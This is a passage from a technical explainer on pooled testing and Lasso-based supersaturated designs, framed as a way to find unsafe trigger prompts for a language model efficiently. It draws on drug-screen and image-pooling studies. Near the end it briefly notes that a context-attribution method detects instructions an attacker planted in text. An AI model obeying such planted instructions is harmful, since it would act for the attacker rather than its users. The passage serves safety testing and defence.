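tests, and that COMP succeeds with about 1/((1 − θ)(1 − β)) × N/c, after rounding the first factor up to a whole number. The two results share the factor N/c and differ only in the multiplier.

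The lower bound follows from how little information a small pool gives. A test gives one bit if it is equally likely to be positive or negative. A pool of eight in the running example is positive only about 4% of the time, so it gives about 0.24 bits. Singling out one set among 8.25 trillion takes 42.9 bits, and therefore at least 179 pools if the tester fixes them all in advance. An adaptive tester can manage with 145 by drawing later pools from those that have already tested positive, because the outcomes of these later pools are much less predictable.

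*Improved Bounds and Algorithms for Sparsity-Constrained Group Testing* (Tan and Scarlett, 2020) covers adaptive testing, which Gandikota and colleagues did not. It gives a simple adaptive algorithm that makes no errors. When the cap is small compared with N/K, the number of tests the algorithm needs approaches N/c as N grows, and no algorithm can do better. *Near-Optimal Sparsity-Constrained Group Testing* (Gebhard, Hahn-Klimroth and colleagues, 2020) gives the upper bound as N/c + K log₂ c tests. It also proves that any scheme whose number of tests is below N/c by a fixed percentage has a real chance of error, even if the scheme is adaptive.

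For fixed pools with a constant cap, the earlier results left a gap of about two: when triggers were very rare, the lower bound was N/c and the upper bound 2N/c. Gebhard and colleagues closed it. If K grows more slowly than √N, the exact threshold is

**2N/(c + 1)**

With a cap of eight, this is about 222 queries instead of 250. The lower bound comes from counting places in the pools. Two candidates that each appear only once, in the same pool, have identical columns. A good design can have very few such pairs, so each pool has at most roughly one candidate that appears in no other pool. Every other candidate needs at least two places. With T pools, the design therefore needs at least T + 2(N − T) places, and it has at most T × c. Rearranging gives T ≥ 2N/(c + 1).

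The design that reaches the threshold follows the same count. In the running example, 222 pools each hold one candidate that appears in no other pool and seven that appear in two pools. If a candidate that appears twice is a trigger, both its pools are positive. If only one pool is positive, the trigger must be that pool's single-appearance candidate. COMP would fail because it would label the single-appearance candidate in every positive pool a trigger. Gebhard and colleagues use SCOMP, which chooses one trigger that explains two positive pools over two triggers that explain one each.

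When K grows like √N or faster, each candidate must appear in more pools, and the threshold is the larger of 2N/(c + 1) and (1 + ⌊θ/(1 − θ)⌋) × N/c, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For θ = 2/3, it is 3N/c. No one has yet found an exact threshold for caps that grow with N. A May 2026 survey by Aldridge and colleagues lists only improved bounds for that case.

These theorems assume that N is very large and that the prevalence shrinks towards zero as N grows, so simply inserting numbers can mislead a tester. With 1,000 candidates and 100 triggers, the formula gives three appearances per candidate, because 100 is 1,000^(2/3). That takes 375 queries at a cap of eight. But one candidate in ten is a trigger, so more than half of the pools would be positive, and about 128 safe candidates would remain as false suspects. The theorems are a better guide in the running example, because only 4% of pools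 are positive and the table of false suspects also supports two to three appearances.

### Ways around the N/c minimum

The minimum of N/c assumes that the tester doesn't know where the triggers are. Knowing how they cluster can lower it. Jain and colleagues studied infections that spread within families, and triggers could cluster in a similar way among prompts generated from the same template. Their algorithm pools a few representatives from several families, marks the families whose pools are positive often enough, and searches only those. The first stage needs N/c tests divided by the number of infected members in an affected family, up to a logarithmic factor.

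This helps only if an affected family has well above log N triggers (about seven for 1,000 candidates), so it gains nothing when there are five triggers in total. The constant in the proof is also about 3,500, so the theorem shows how the number of tests grows but doesn't give a usable count for a collection of this size.

Without a cap, more informative outcomes can reduce the number of queries. McMorrow and colleagues analysed tests that identify the first positive item in an ordered pool. A judge who reads the answers to a pool of prompts in order and stops at the first unsafe one would produce this kind of outcome. The tester can put all the candidates in every query, each time in a new random order. Every trigger is equally likely to come first, so the tester only has to repeat this until each one has done so. For K triggers, K ln(K/δ) queries are enough to keep the chance of error below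 δ. For five triggers and a 5% chance of error, that is 23 queries, which is fewer than the counting bound for yes/no outcomes and does not depend on N.

With a cap on pool size, the number of queries again depends on N, the number of candidates. The query count in the theorem rises by a factor of 1/(1 − e^(−Kc/N)), roughly one divided by the chance that a pool contains any trigger. With a cap of eight, the factor is 25.5, so 23 queries become 587. This increase applies to the theorem's random design, and simpler designs can need far fewer queries when there are so few triggers. If the tester divides the 1,000 candidates into 125 pools and queries each once, the outcomes identify all five triggers unless two of them share a pool, which happens about 7% of the time.

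McMorrow and colleagues also proved that no fixed design can do much better. When c is at most (N − K)/K, any such design needs at least (1 − 2δ)(N − K)/c queries, or 112 in this example with a 5% chance of error. A tester who learns the name of the first trigger can skip most of the splitting of positive pools, but must still put every candidate in some pool.

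## How do supersaturated designs separate individual effects, and what does a cap do to them?

If the judge gives each pool a harm score instead of a yes or no, the tester can try to estimate how much each candidate adds to that score. Statisticians built supersaturated designs for problems of this kind. A supersaturated design is an experiment with fewer runs than factors, and its analysis relies on the assumption that few factors matter. Here the runs are queries and the factors are candidate prompts.

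*On the construction of multi-level supersaturated designs* traces the idea to Satterthwaite, who in 1959 proposed designs with randomly chosen factor settings. In *Quick Analysis Methods for Random Balance Screening Experiments* (1959), Anscombe recommended a simple test of each factor on its own. Booth and Cox studied the designs systematically in 1962 and used a computer to search for good ones. Little work followed until 1993, when Dennis Lin published a general construction based on Hadamard matrices, which are square tables of +1 and −1 in which any two columns agree in exactly half the rows. Keeping only the half of the rows where one chosen column is +1 gives a supersaturated design. For example, a matrix with 12 rows gives a design for 10 factors in 6 runs.

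None of these early designs had a cap. Each factor was typically at its high setting in about half of the runs, so if the factors were prompts, pools would hold about half of the candidates.

### Why least squares fails and the Lasso can work

The usual analysis assumes a main-effects model:

**y = β₀ + Xβ + ε**

Here y lists the scores of the T pools, β₀ is a baseline, β lists the coefficients of the N candidates, and ε is random noise with standard deviation σ. The design matrix X has a +1 where a pool contains a candidate and a −1 (instead of the earlier 0) where it does not. Adding a candidate to a pool changes its entry from −1 to +1, which raises the expected score by twice its coefficient. This increase, D, is the candidate's main effect. Under the model, D is the same whatever else is in the pool.

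Least squares, the standard way to fit such a model, chooses the effects that minimise the squared differences between predicted and observed scores. With fewer pools than candidates, infinitely many sets of effects fit the scores perfectly. The repaired four-prompt design, whose pools ABC, AD and CD scored 0.5, 1.25 and 0.75, is a small example. If a pool of safe prompts scores 0, all three rows of this table fit exactly:

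| A adds | B adds | C adds | D adds | Sum of absolute sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 1 | 2 |

The Lasso, a method that Robert Tibshirani published in 1996, chooses between such solutions by adding a penalty for the total size of the effects. It minimises

**(1/2T) × (sum of squared errors) + w × (sum of the absolute sizes of the β's)**

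where w is a weight that the analyst sets. A larger w forces more of the effects to exactly zero. In the example, the second row has the smallest total of all the perfect fits, and it is also the one with only two triggers.

The explanation with the smallest total can be wrong. If the three pools score 2, 1 and 1, the Lasso selects the explanation in which A and C each add 1, for a total of 2. If B actually adds 2 and D adds 1, for a total of 3, the Lasso has selected the wrong two prompts. The risk is greatest when there are many triggers relative to the number of pools, or when candidates appear in nearly the same pools.

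In practice the Lasso is one step in a longer procedure. Smucker and colleagues used the following version in 2024, often called the Gauss-Lasso:

1. Shift and scale the columns so that each has an average of zero and the same length.
2. Fit the Lasso at many values of w, from one that removes every candidate down to one close to zero.
3. At each value, discard estimates that are very small or that point in the wrong direction.
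4. Refit the survivors by least squares, which works now that there are few of them. Keep the set with the best value of the Bayesian information criterion, which weighs a close fit against the number of candidates used.

The refit matters because the penalty makes the Lasso underestimate the size of every effect. An analyst who knows which direction to expect can discard effects in the wrong direction. Smucker and colleagues knew the direction because they were looking for compounds that inhibit an enzyme, and a safety tester knows it because they are looking for prompts that raise a harm score.

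### Choosing pools with a criterion and a cap

The analysis works better when columns are unlike one another. Statisticians measure how alike two columns are by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. If both columns have equal numbers of +1s and −1s and the sum is zero, the two effects can be estimated independently. Booth and Cox proposed minimising the average square of this sum over all pairs of columns, a criterion called E(s²).

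E(s²) assumes every column is balanced, which a tight cap makes impossible. In a design with 320 pools where each candidate appears four times, each column has four +1s and 316 −1s. Smucker and colleagues therefore used the unconditional version, UE(s²), which drops the balance requirement and also includes the product of each column with a column of 1s for the baseline.

They called their designs CRowS, for Constrained Row Screening. A CRowS design minimises UE(s²) while no row has more than c entries of +1. An exact minimum is hard to find, so they used an exchange algorithm:

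1. Start with a random design that respects the cap.
2. Go through the first row entry by entry. Switch an entry between +1 and −1 if this lowers UE(s²) and the row stays within the cap.
3. For each candidate in that pool, find the candidate outside it whose exchange would lower UE(s²) the most, and swap the two if there is an improvement.
4. Do the same for every other row, and repeat the whole pass until no change helps.
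5. Run the search from 100 random starting designs and keep the best result.

The swaps are necessary because a full pool has no room for another candidate. Without them, the algorithm could change a full pool only by removing a member.

A short derivation shows what the algorithm can and cannot change. Let candidates i and j appear in a_i and a_j pools, and let λ be the number of pools they share. Their entries agree in the λ pools that hold both and in the T − a_i − a_j + λ pools that hold neither. They disagree in the other a_i + a_j − 2λ pools. The product of the columns is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements:

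**T − 2(a_i + a_j) + 4λ**

With 320 pools and four appearances per candidate, the product is 304 if two candidates share no pool and 308 if they share one. Smucker and colleagues published a design in 2026 with 640 compounds and a cap of eight, and its root-mean-square product is 304.201. With 1,280 compounds and two appearances each, the product is 312 or 316, and the published root-mean-square is 312.050.

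Each extra appearance lowers the product by 2, so full pools score better on the criterion as long as they hold well under half of the candidates. A pool of eight always contains 28 pairs, so once all the pools are full, the total number of pairings is fixed. The algorithm can then only spread these pairings out so that as few pairs as possible share a pool twice.

UE(s²) changes little when two compounds share more than one pool, even though such repeats can make a design fail. For 1,280 compounds, Smucker and colleagues also built a design by filling the pools at random, with eight compounds per pool and two pools per compound. Its UE(s²) value matches the CRowS design's to every published digit. But a second measure they report, based on the squared number of pools each pair shares, implies that 15 pairs in the random design share both of their pools. The two compounds in each of those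 pairs have identical columns, so no analysis can separate their effects. The CRowS design has no such pairs.

Other authors have warned against relying on these criteria. Deng, Lin and Wang (1999), in *A resolution rank criterion for supersaturated designs*, concluded that E(s²) is in general an inadequate measure of design quality. Stallrich, Young and colleagues (2023), in *An Optimal Design Framework for Lasso Sign Recovery*, point out that a UE(s²)-optimal design exists for 100 factors in two runs but would be useless.

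For the running example of 1,000 candidates and a cap of eight, the tester may not need the exchange algorithm. The shifted grid from the previous section fills every pool, gives each candidate the same number of appearances, and puts no two candidates in the same pool more than once. No design with full pools and equal appearances has a lower UE(s²). The algorithm is more useful when the numbers don't divide evenly.

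### What the cap does to precision

When two columns have a product of 304 out of a possible 320, most of the agreement comes from pools that contain neither candidate, so the product can make the columns look more alike than they are. The precision of each estimate and the correlation between candidates show the effects of a cap more clearly.

For precision, ignore the other candidates for a moment. The simplest estimate of a candidate's effect is the average score of the a pools that contain it minus the average score of the T − a pools that do not. Its standard error is

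**σ√(1/a + 1/(T − a))**

With 320 pools, the standard error is 0.50σ for a candidate that appears in four pools and 0.71σ for one that appears in two. Without a cap, the standard error would be 0.11σ, because each candidate could appear in 160 pools. Under a tight cap, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the few pools that contain the candidate.

Since a = Tc/N when pools are full, the standard error under a tight cap is roughly σ√(N/(Tc)). Halving the cap or doubling the number of candidates therefore doubles the number of queries needed for the same precision. The same ratio, N/c, sets the minimum number of queries for yes/no outcomes. Without a cap, the standard error is 2σ/√T, which does not depend on the number of candidates.

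The correlation between two candidates that each appear a times and share λ pools is

**(λT − a²) / (a(T − a))**

With 320 pools, two candidates that share one pool have a correlation of about 0.24 if each appears in four pools and 0.50 if each appears in two. Candidates that never share a pool have a correlation very close to zero. If a trigger raises the result of each of its pools by D, the simple estimate for each candidate that shares one pool with it is too high by the correlation times D. With a cap of eight candidates per pool, a trigger that appears in four pools shares one with each of 28 other candidates, and each of them seems to have about a quarter of the trigger's effect. If the trigger appears in two pools, there are 14 such candidates, and each seems to have about half of its effect.

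Some correlation is unavoidable in any supersaturated design. *Sequential Supersaturated Screening Experiments* (Han, Mylona and colleagues, 2026) uses a lower bound due to Lloyd Welch, which is about 0.04 for 320 runs and 640 factors. In the capped design, the root-mean-square correlation over all pairs is about 0.05, so the cap barely increases the typical correlation, but it concentrates the correlation in the 4% of pairs that share a pool.

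The number of appearances therefore matters a great deal when scores are noisy. Suppose that one of the 1,000 candidates is a trigger, that the tester knows how much it adds to a score, and that no two candidates share more than one pool. A false candidate fits the scores better than the trigger if noise outweighs the difference in the pools where only one of them appears. There are 2(a − λ) such pools, so the probability is Φ(−D√(2(a − λ))/(2σ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Adding this up over the other 999 candidates gives the average number that fit better than the real trigger:

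| Effect of the trigger (D) | 1,000 queries, one prompt each | 250 queries, two appearances | 375 queries, three appearances | 500 queries, four appearances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 79 | 24 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 3σ | 17 | 1.6 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| 4σ | 2.3 | 0.06 | 0.001 | below 0.0001 |

About 250 queries are usually enough to identify a strong trigger, but a weak one is still ambiguous after 500. Pooling also uses a quarter as many queries as testing each prompt once and still does better, because each prompt gets two readings instead of one. That advantage depends on a pool's score being no noisier than a single prompt's, and on a trigger adding as much to the score in a pool as it does alone. If single-prompt scores have almost no noise, testing prompts one at a time makes few errors, so a second reading helps little.

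### Why uncapped pools hold half the candidates

The expression 1/a + 1/(T − a) is smallest when a = T/2, so without a cap the best pools hold half the candidates, or 500 in the running example. For yes/no outcomes, the best size was about 139.

With five triggers, a pool of 500 contains at least one about 97% of the time, so a yes/no outcome would nearly always be yes and the tester would learn almost nothing from it. A score keeps rising as more triggers enter the pool, so the tester can attribute part of it to some triggers and look for the effects of others in what remains. Every pool's score helps estimate each candidate's effect, because the tester compares the pools that contain the candidate with those that don't. This comparison is most precise when the two groups are equal in size.

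Stallrich and colleagues reach the same optimum by analyzing the Lasso. Because the procedure scales every column to the same length, a candidate's effect is multiplied by 2√(f(1 − f)), where f is the share of pools that contain the candidate. This factor is 1 when f is one half. It falls to 0.22 when the candidate appears in four of 320 pools, and to 0.16 when it appears in two.

This optimum requires scores that add up, and they may not if the judge's scale has a fixed maximum. The scores then behave more like yes/no outcomes, and the best pool would probably contain far fewer than half the prompts. This matters less with a cap of eight prompts per pool, because few pools contain more than one trigger.

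Knowing the direction of the effects also changes which design is best. Stallrich and colleagues studied idealised designs in which every pair of columns has the same correlation. They proved that if all the effects are positive, a small positive correlation gives the Lasso a better chance of finding the right factors than no correlation does. The Lasso's penalty pulls every estimate towards zero, and with K equal effects, a correlation of r divides this pull by 1 + r(K − 1). In their example with four active factors, the best correlation was 0.14, which reduces the pull by 30%. No supersaturated design has exactly this structure, and a tight cap leaves little freedom to approach it, because it forces nearly every pair to have a correlation just below zero.

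### Simulations with different caps

In their 2024 paper, Smucker and colleagues built designs for 144 compounds in 96 wells with every cap from 2 to 144. They then simulated experiments in which one compound was active and added between 0.75σ and 2σ to its wells. The cap stopped making a measurable difference somewhere between 60 and 70, slightly below half of the compounds. The standard-error formula explains why the threshold is not sharper:

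| Cap (c) | Average appearances | Standard error of one effect |
|---|---|---|
| 72 | 48 | 0.20σ |
| 60 | 40 | 0.21σ |
| 30 | 20 | 0.25σ |
| 10 | 6.7 | 0.40σ |
| 5 | 3.3 | 0.56σ |

Lowering the cap from 72 to 60 increases the standard error by less than 2%. A cap of 10 roughly doubles it, and a cap of 5 nearly triples it.

Smucker and colleagues found that caps as low as five or ten still separated active from inactive compounds reliably if the effect was large enough. Among 143 inactive compounds, the highest estimate that arises by chance is typically about 2.6 standard errors, which is about 0.5σ with a cap of 72, 1.0σ with a cap of ten and 1.5σ with a cap of five. With a cap of five or ten, an effect of 2σ therefore usually stands out, but one of 1σ does not.

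They also compared CRowS with two existing methods, again with a single active compound. The first, the usual approach, tests one compound per well and counts a compound as a hit if its reading exceeds the 95th percentile of the noise. By design, this flags 5% of inactive compounds, and it detects an active compound that adds 2σ to the reading only about 64% of the time. One-per-well testing needs as many wells as there are compounds, while the pooled designs used 85 to 99 wells for 96, 150 or 192 compounds. CRowS detected active compounds more often than one-per-well testing did. Its detection rate was clearly lower with a cap of ten compounds per well than with caps of 30 and 50.

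The second method, poolHiTS, also accepts a cap. It arranges compounds in layers of pools, much like the shifted grid, but turns each reading into a yes or no before the analysis. CRowS detected more active compounds than poolHiTS, which produced too many false positives in most settings. Part of the difference probably comes from poolHiTS discarding the size of each reading, though the two methods also use different pools. Smucker and colleagues initially assumed the noise level and the background reading were known, but the ranking stayed the same when they estimated both from 12 extra wells.

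These results are favourable to pooling because the simulated data follow the main-effects model exactly. They show how well the method recovers additive effects, but not whether prompts have additive effects.

### Missed triggers and false alarms

Smucker and colleagues (2026) used simulations to compare three ways of building pools and 13 ways of analysing them. Each design used 320 wells to test between 500 and 1,280 compounds, about 1% of which were active. An active compound added between 1σ and 4σ.

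How the pools were constructed made little difference. The comparison covered CRowS, random filling and MAPS (matrix-augmented pooling strategy). MAPS sets a minimum number of appearances instead of a cap, so some of its pools held 16 compounds. CRowS was clearly better only with 960 compounds, where the numbers don't divide evenly. It placed each compound in two or three wells, while MAPS placed each in only two. Random filling was impossible at that size because it requires every compound to appear equally often.

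The choice of analysis mattered much more. The comparison scored each method by log(TPR/FPR), where TPR is the share of active compounds it finds and FPR is the share of inactive compounds it wrongly flags. The best method was a new version of the Gauss-Lasso. At each penalty weight, it finds the largest estimate in the wrong direction, which must be noise, and discards every smaller estimate in the right direction. Its average score of 5.44 corresponds to a TPR about 230 times its FPR. The elastic net, which adds a penalty on squared effects to the Lasso, scored lowest at 3.21, which corresponds to a ratio of about 25.

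But the elastic net found the largest number of active compounds, and the winning method found fewer than the other methods that Smucker and colleagues examined closely. The measure favors cautious methods because it grows without limit as false alarms approach zero, whereas the detection rate cannot exceed 100%. Smucker and colleagues acknowledge this and chose the measure because false alarms are expensive in drug screening. For researchers who also want to find smaller effects, they suggest an intermediate method, a Gauss-Lasso that discards estimates below half the size of the largest one.

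For large screens, one version of the design with four appearances per compound adds an even stricter check, keeping a hit only if at least three of its four wells are more than 3σ above the background. This reduced the false-alarm rate from 0.15% to about 0.006%, or from 15 false alarms to fewer than one in a screen of 10,000 compounds. The check also misses some active compounds. Under a normal distribution, a compound that adds 4σ passes about 88% of the time, one that adds 3σ passes 31% of the time, and one that adds 2σ passes about 1% of the time.

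A tester looking for unsafe prompts would usually want the opposite balance. Among 1,000 candidates, a false-alarm rate of 2% adds only about 20 retests, while a missed trigger may go unnoticed until the model is in use. A lenient analysis, followed by individual tests of every prompt it flags, therefore seems to suit this task better than the method that won the comparison.

Cross-validation, a common default for choosing the penalty weight, does not predictably balance missed factors against false alarms. It fits the model to part of the data and chooses the weight that best predicts the rest, which is not necessarily the weight that best identifies the active factors. In simulations with 12 to 18 runs and 22 to 26 factors, *The use of cross validation in the analysis of designed experiments* (2025) found that the cross-validated Lasso detected the fewest active factors of the methods compared.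 Leaving out one run at a time detected the most, but also raised the most false alarms. With larger designs, Han and colleagues found that the cross-validated Lasso typically selected about 19 of 80 factors when only five were active.

### Adding queries in rounds

Han and colleagues propose a sequential method that spreads the runs over several rounds. After each round, it fits a Lasso to all the data so far, drops the factors with the weakest estimates, and selects those with the strongest. In one simulated example with 80 factors, the first round used 40 runs, eliminated 64 factors and selected two. Two more rounds, of seven and two runs, found the remaining three active factors and eliminated the rest.

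With 80 factors, five of them strongly active, the sequential method flagged 2% of the inactive factors on average, compared with 20% for a cross-validated Lasso that used the same number of runs in a single round. The sequential method also missed 14% of the active factors, compared with 3% for the Lasso. When the effects were weaker, it missed 42% and the Lasso missed 25%. The single-round Lasso may be preferable for a safety tester, since retesting the 20% of 75 inactive candidates that it wrongly flags takes only 15 queries.

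Han and colleagues did not study a cap, but their example suggests that limiting pools to eight factors would mainly affect the first round, which used 40 of the 49 runs. Each factor would appear in four of those 40 runs instead of about 20, and the standard error of its effect would rise from 0.32σ to 0.53σ. Only 16 factors remained after that round, so a pool of eight would hold half of them, which is the ideal size.

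## What have pooled screens found in laboratories and in language models?

The simulations in the previous section assumed that effects add up and that nothing goes wrong inside a pool. Researchers can check these assumptions by hiding an item with a known effect among items without one and seeing whether the analysis identifies it. Two recent drug screens did this under a cap on pool size. Machine-learning researchers have run similar searches on images and on the sentences in a prompt.

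### One enzyme inhibitor among 30 inert compounds

VIM-2 is an enzyme that helps bacteria resist antibiotics. In their 2024 paper, Smucker and colleagues hid L-captopril, a known inhibitor of VIM-2, among 30 compounds known to have no effect on it.

They first checked whether the inert compounds changed captopril's effect. On a pilot plate, they tested captopril alone and with 5, 10 or 30 inert compounds, three times each. Inhibition stayed the same, and it was large compared with the variation between wells.

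They then ran four pooled experiments on a single 96-well plate, using CRowS designs. Each compound had the same concentration in every pool, regardless of how many other compounds the pool contained. In the table, the standard errors come from the formula in the previous section, and the appearances without a cap are calculated by assuming that each pool held about half of the compounds.

| Wells | Cap | Average appearances | Standard error of one effect | Captopril found? | Possible false alarms |
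|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | none | about 13 | 0.39σ | yes | 1 |
| 16 | none | about 8 | 0.50σ | yes | 0 |
| 24 | 10 | 7.7 | 0.44σ | yes | 1 |
| 24 | 5 | 3.9 | 0.56σ | no | 0 |

The experiments with caps of ten and five used the same number of wells, so a shortage of wells can't explain why only the first found captopril. But each cap was run only once. The standard error with a cap of five was only slightly higher than in the 16-well experiment, which did find captopril. Since captopril's effect was so large in the pilot, the loss of precision may not fully explain the miss, and a mistake in filling a few wells could have done as much damage. The result suggests that very small pools can be a problem, but it doesn't establish a threshold between five and ten.

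The possible false alarm was the same compound in both experiments, a salt of adenosine triphosphate. Smucker and colleagues treat it as an ordinary error, at a rate of about 3%. But if each false alarm were a random one of the 30 inert compounds, the two would match only one time in 30, so this compound may have a slight real effect.

Because captopril was the only inhibitor, these experiments could not show what happens when two active compounds share a well. Smucker and colleagues simulated that case, with an interaction half the size of each compound's own effect. Surprisingly, compounds became harder to detect when they strengthened each other and easier to detect when they weakened each other. The loss of detection affected small effects and designs with a cap of ten.

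The coding of the design probably explains this. The interaction term multiplies two entries that are each +1 or −1, so it is +1 when a well contains neither compound and −1 when it contains only one. A positive interaction of this size therefore halves the apparent effect of a compound whose partner is absent, and with a tight cap the partner is nearly always absent. This makes the simulation a poor guide to pools that hold two triggers.

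### A search for antimicrobials with eight compounds per well

In a screen published in 2026, Smucker and colleagues looked for a compound that blocks MtlD, an enzyme that many bacteria need to process the sugar alcohol mannitol. When MtlD is blocked and mannitol is present, a toxic intermediate builds up. Many compounds stop bacteria from growing for other reasons, so the researchers tested every pool on both an ordinary strain and a mutant that an MtlD inhibitor cannot harm. A true hit stops only the ordinary strain from growing.

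An earlier screen of 10,000 compounds had tested each one once, in its own well. It produced 140 apparent inhibitors of the ordinary strain, 40 of which seemed not to inhibit the mutant. The researchers retested all 140 in duplicate and confirmed none. They planned to screen hundreds of thousands of compounds, and at that scale even a 1% false-alarm rate would be very expensive. Pooling let them test each compound several times while using fewer wells than compounds.

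They agreed that eight compounds per well was practical, and ran four trials to see how many compounds they could test in 320 wells. Each trial included two antibiotics as controls: chloramphenicol, which behaves like a true hit in this test, and carbenicillin, which stops both strains. The fourth column below is a calculation of the highest estimate typically expected among the inactive compounds if noise were the only source of error.

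| Compounds | Appearances | Standard error of one effect | Highest estimate by chance | Controls identified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 or 6 | 0.45σ | 1.4σ | yes |
| 640 | 4 | 0.50σ | 1.6σ | yes |
| 960 | 2 or 3 | 0.61σ | 2.0σ | no |
| 1,280 | 2 | 0.71σ | 2.3σ | no |

The analysis selected chloramphenicol and four presumed false alarms with 500 compounds, chloramphenicol and two presumed false alarms with 640, and neither control with 960 or 1,280. When the researchers separately plotted the wells that contained the controls, they could still see signs of the expected inhibition. The antibiotics seemed to be working in the pools, but two or three readings were not enough to distinguish them from about a thousand other compounds.

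All four trials had the same cap and the same number of wells, so they measure the effect of fewer appearances per compound, not of the cap itself. But lowering the cap to four with 640 compounds would also leave each compound with two appearances, and would probably cause a similar failure.

The researchers chose the 640-compound design for their first real screen, which tested 10,240 compounds on 16 plates. It used 5,120 pooled wells per strain, half as many as testing each compound separately would take. The main analysis flagged 1.1% of the compounds, or more than 100, as stopping only the ordinary strain, compared with 0.4% in the earlier one-per-well screen. The 1.1% was also almost four times the false-alarm rate in the trial with the same design. The real plates were messier than the trial plates. Some had more inhibited wells than such rare hits could explain, and the mutant grew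 less than the ordinary strain throughout because it couldn't feed on the mannitol.

Smucker and colleagues next used the repeated readings to apply the three-out-of-four-wells check from the previous section, but with a threshold of two standard deviations instead of three. This check, which is impossible with only one reading per compound, left eight candidates, two of which also passed at three standard deviations.

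So far, none of the eight has proved to be a true hit. This is weak evidence against pooling, because the researchers expect true hits to be as rare as one in 100,000. At that rate, there is about a 10% chance that 10,240 compounds include at least one. The earlier screen of 10,000 compounds probably included no true hits either, so comparing the two screens shows how many false leads each method produced but not which is better at finding true hits.

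In the February 2026 preprint, Smucker and colleagues attributed the lack of confirmed hits to this rarity. In the version published in October, they added that a compound must also get through the bacterial cell wall. They also said that the results do not validate the method for weaker hits in real screening, so the controls provide evidence only about strong effects.

### Other pooled drug screens

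Pooling remains controversial among drug researchers. Smucker and colleagues cite successful screens going back to the 1990s, but also reports of compounds that react or clump together in a well, making their effects hard to separate.

Two other recent screens had more success. In *Scalable, compressed phenotypic screening using pooled perturbations*, Liu, Kattan and colleagues applied several treatments to the same cells and used computation to separate their effects. *Compressed phenotypic screens for complex multicellular models and high-content assays* (2023), an earlier paper from the same laboratory, reports that pooled designs were more efficient than conventional ones in benchmarks with a collection of highly active compounds. The laboratory then tested pools of proteins found around tumours on miniature pancreatic tumours grown from patients' cells, and saw reproducible changes in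 the tumour cells.

The benchmarks used highly active compounds, which are a difficult case for pooling because it works best when few items have any effect. The type of measurement may have helped, since microscope images record many features of each cell and two compounds can leave different traces in the same pool. A language model's response also contains much more information than a single harm score. If a pool mixes questions about medicines, locks and tax forms, an unsafe passage about locks points to the prompt that caused it.

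The second group, Hongchao Ji and colleagues, developed the MAPS design to study which proteins drugs bind to. The design fixes a minimum number of appearances, which is sensible given how the antimicrobial trials failed, but prompt testers would still need to add a cap on pool size.

### Firearm images in groups of up to 16

Liang and Zou tested their method of merging images inside a network on 48,800 photographs, about 50 (0.1%) of which showed firearms. They first trained the network to flag groups that contained a firearm, using equal numbers of groups with and without one.

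Their most efficient version started with groups of 16, merged the images in stages, and split positive groups into smaller ones. It found every firearm image with 26% of the computation needed to test each image separately. It wrongly flagged 0.02% of the images, compared with 0.18% for individual testing, because it flagged an image only after several positive tests.

The results depended on where the network merged the images. Averaging the pixels found 92% of the firearm images in groups of two and 64% in groups of four. Merging the features that the network had extracted from each image found all of them at every group size. With only about 50 firearm images, that method's true miss rate could still be as high as about 6%.

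Larger groups caused many more false alarms, however. In the version that follows Dorfman's two-stage scheme, every positive group leads to one retest per member, so the published totals reveal how many groups tested positive. These are the figures when the network merges features in a single step:

| Group size | Groups | Groups that tested positive | Total tests | Total if every group result were correct |
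|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24,400 | 117 | 24,634 | about 24,500 |
| 4 | 12,200 | 195 | 12,980 | about 12,400 |
| 8 | 6,100 | 282 | 8,356 | about 6,500 |
| 16 | 3,050 | 393 | 9,338 | about 3,850 |

At most about 50 groups can contain a firearm, so most of the positive groups were false alarms. Increasing the group size from 8 to 16 raised the total number of tests, although Dorfman's formula predicts a large saving at this prevalence. The best pool size therefore depends on both how rare positive items are and how reliable pooled results are at each size.

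Training on equal numbers of positive and negative groups may have made the network more likely to flag a group. This bias is useful in a two-stage search because retests correct false alarms but not misses.

Liang and Zou also tried pools fixed in advance. They put each image in two groups of four and cleared it if either group tested negative, which is the COMP rule. This took 24,400 tests, half as many as testing each image separately, and again found every firearm image. It wrongly flagged 0.11% of the images, or about 54, which a second round could check with few extra tests. Few other trials have combined a small cap on pool size, two pools per item and yes/no outcomes on real data, but this one used a network trained for the purpose, and Liang and Zou left text for future work.

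### Tracing a response to parts of its context

The closest experiments with language models start from a response and look for the parts of the prompt that caused it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete random sets of sentences and use the Lasso to estimate how much each sentence contributes. In their example with 98 sentences and 32 runs, two sentences accounted for most of the response. Removing both changed the response's probability, on their rescaled measure, by about the sum of the changes from removing each alone, so the main-effects model fitted well in that case.

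They also tested the method on two small open models, using up to 1,000 examples from each of three collections of questions and news articles. They removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the probability of the original response fell. With only 32 runs, the method consistently identified more influential sentences than methods based on the model's attention weights, its gradients, or the similarity between each sentence and the response. When an attacker had planted instructions in the text, the method ranked them as the most influential part more than 95% of the time.

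These results come from pools without a cap, since each run keeps about half of the sentences. By the standard-error formula, limiting each run to eight of the 98 sentences would raise the number of runs needed for the same precision from 32 to about 107, which is more than the 98 needed to delete the sentences one at a time. The savings therefore depend on large pools, and a tester who can put only eight prompts in a query should not expect the same savings.

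A newer result removes the dependence on the number of items altogether. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, estimate the probability of a response after deleting any one token (a word or part of a word) from the context. Doing this directly takes one run per token. Their algorithm estimates all the values with an error proportional to ε, using a number of evaluations that grows as

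**√(log(1/ε)) / ε**

Halving the permitted error slightly more than doubles the number of evaluations, but doubling the number of tokens doesn't change it. Liaw and colleagues also proved that no algorithm with the same kind of access can reduce the number of evaluations by more than a constant factor.

The method replaces deletion with a gradual weight, where 0 keeps a token and 1 removes it. It then works as follows:

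1. Run the model on the full prompt and calculate the gradient, which gives the effect of slightly reducing the weight of each token.
2. Choose a random combination of tokens and calculate how the gradient changes in that direction. This captures part of the interactions between tokens.
3. Repeat this with other random combinations, and average the results after discarding the most extreme ones.
4. For the few tokens with the largest expected errors, delete the token and measure the effect directly.

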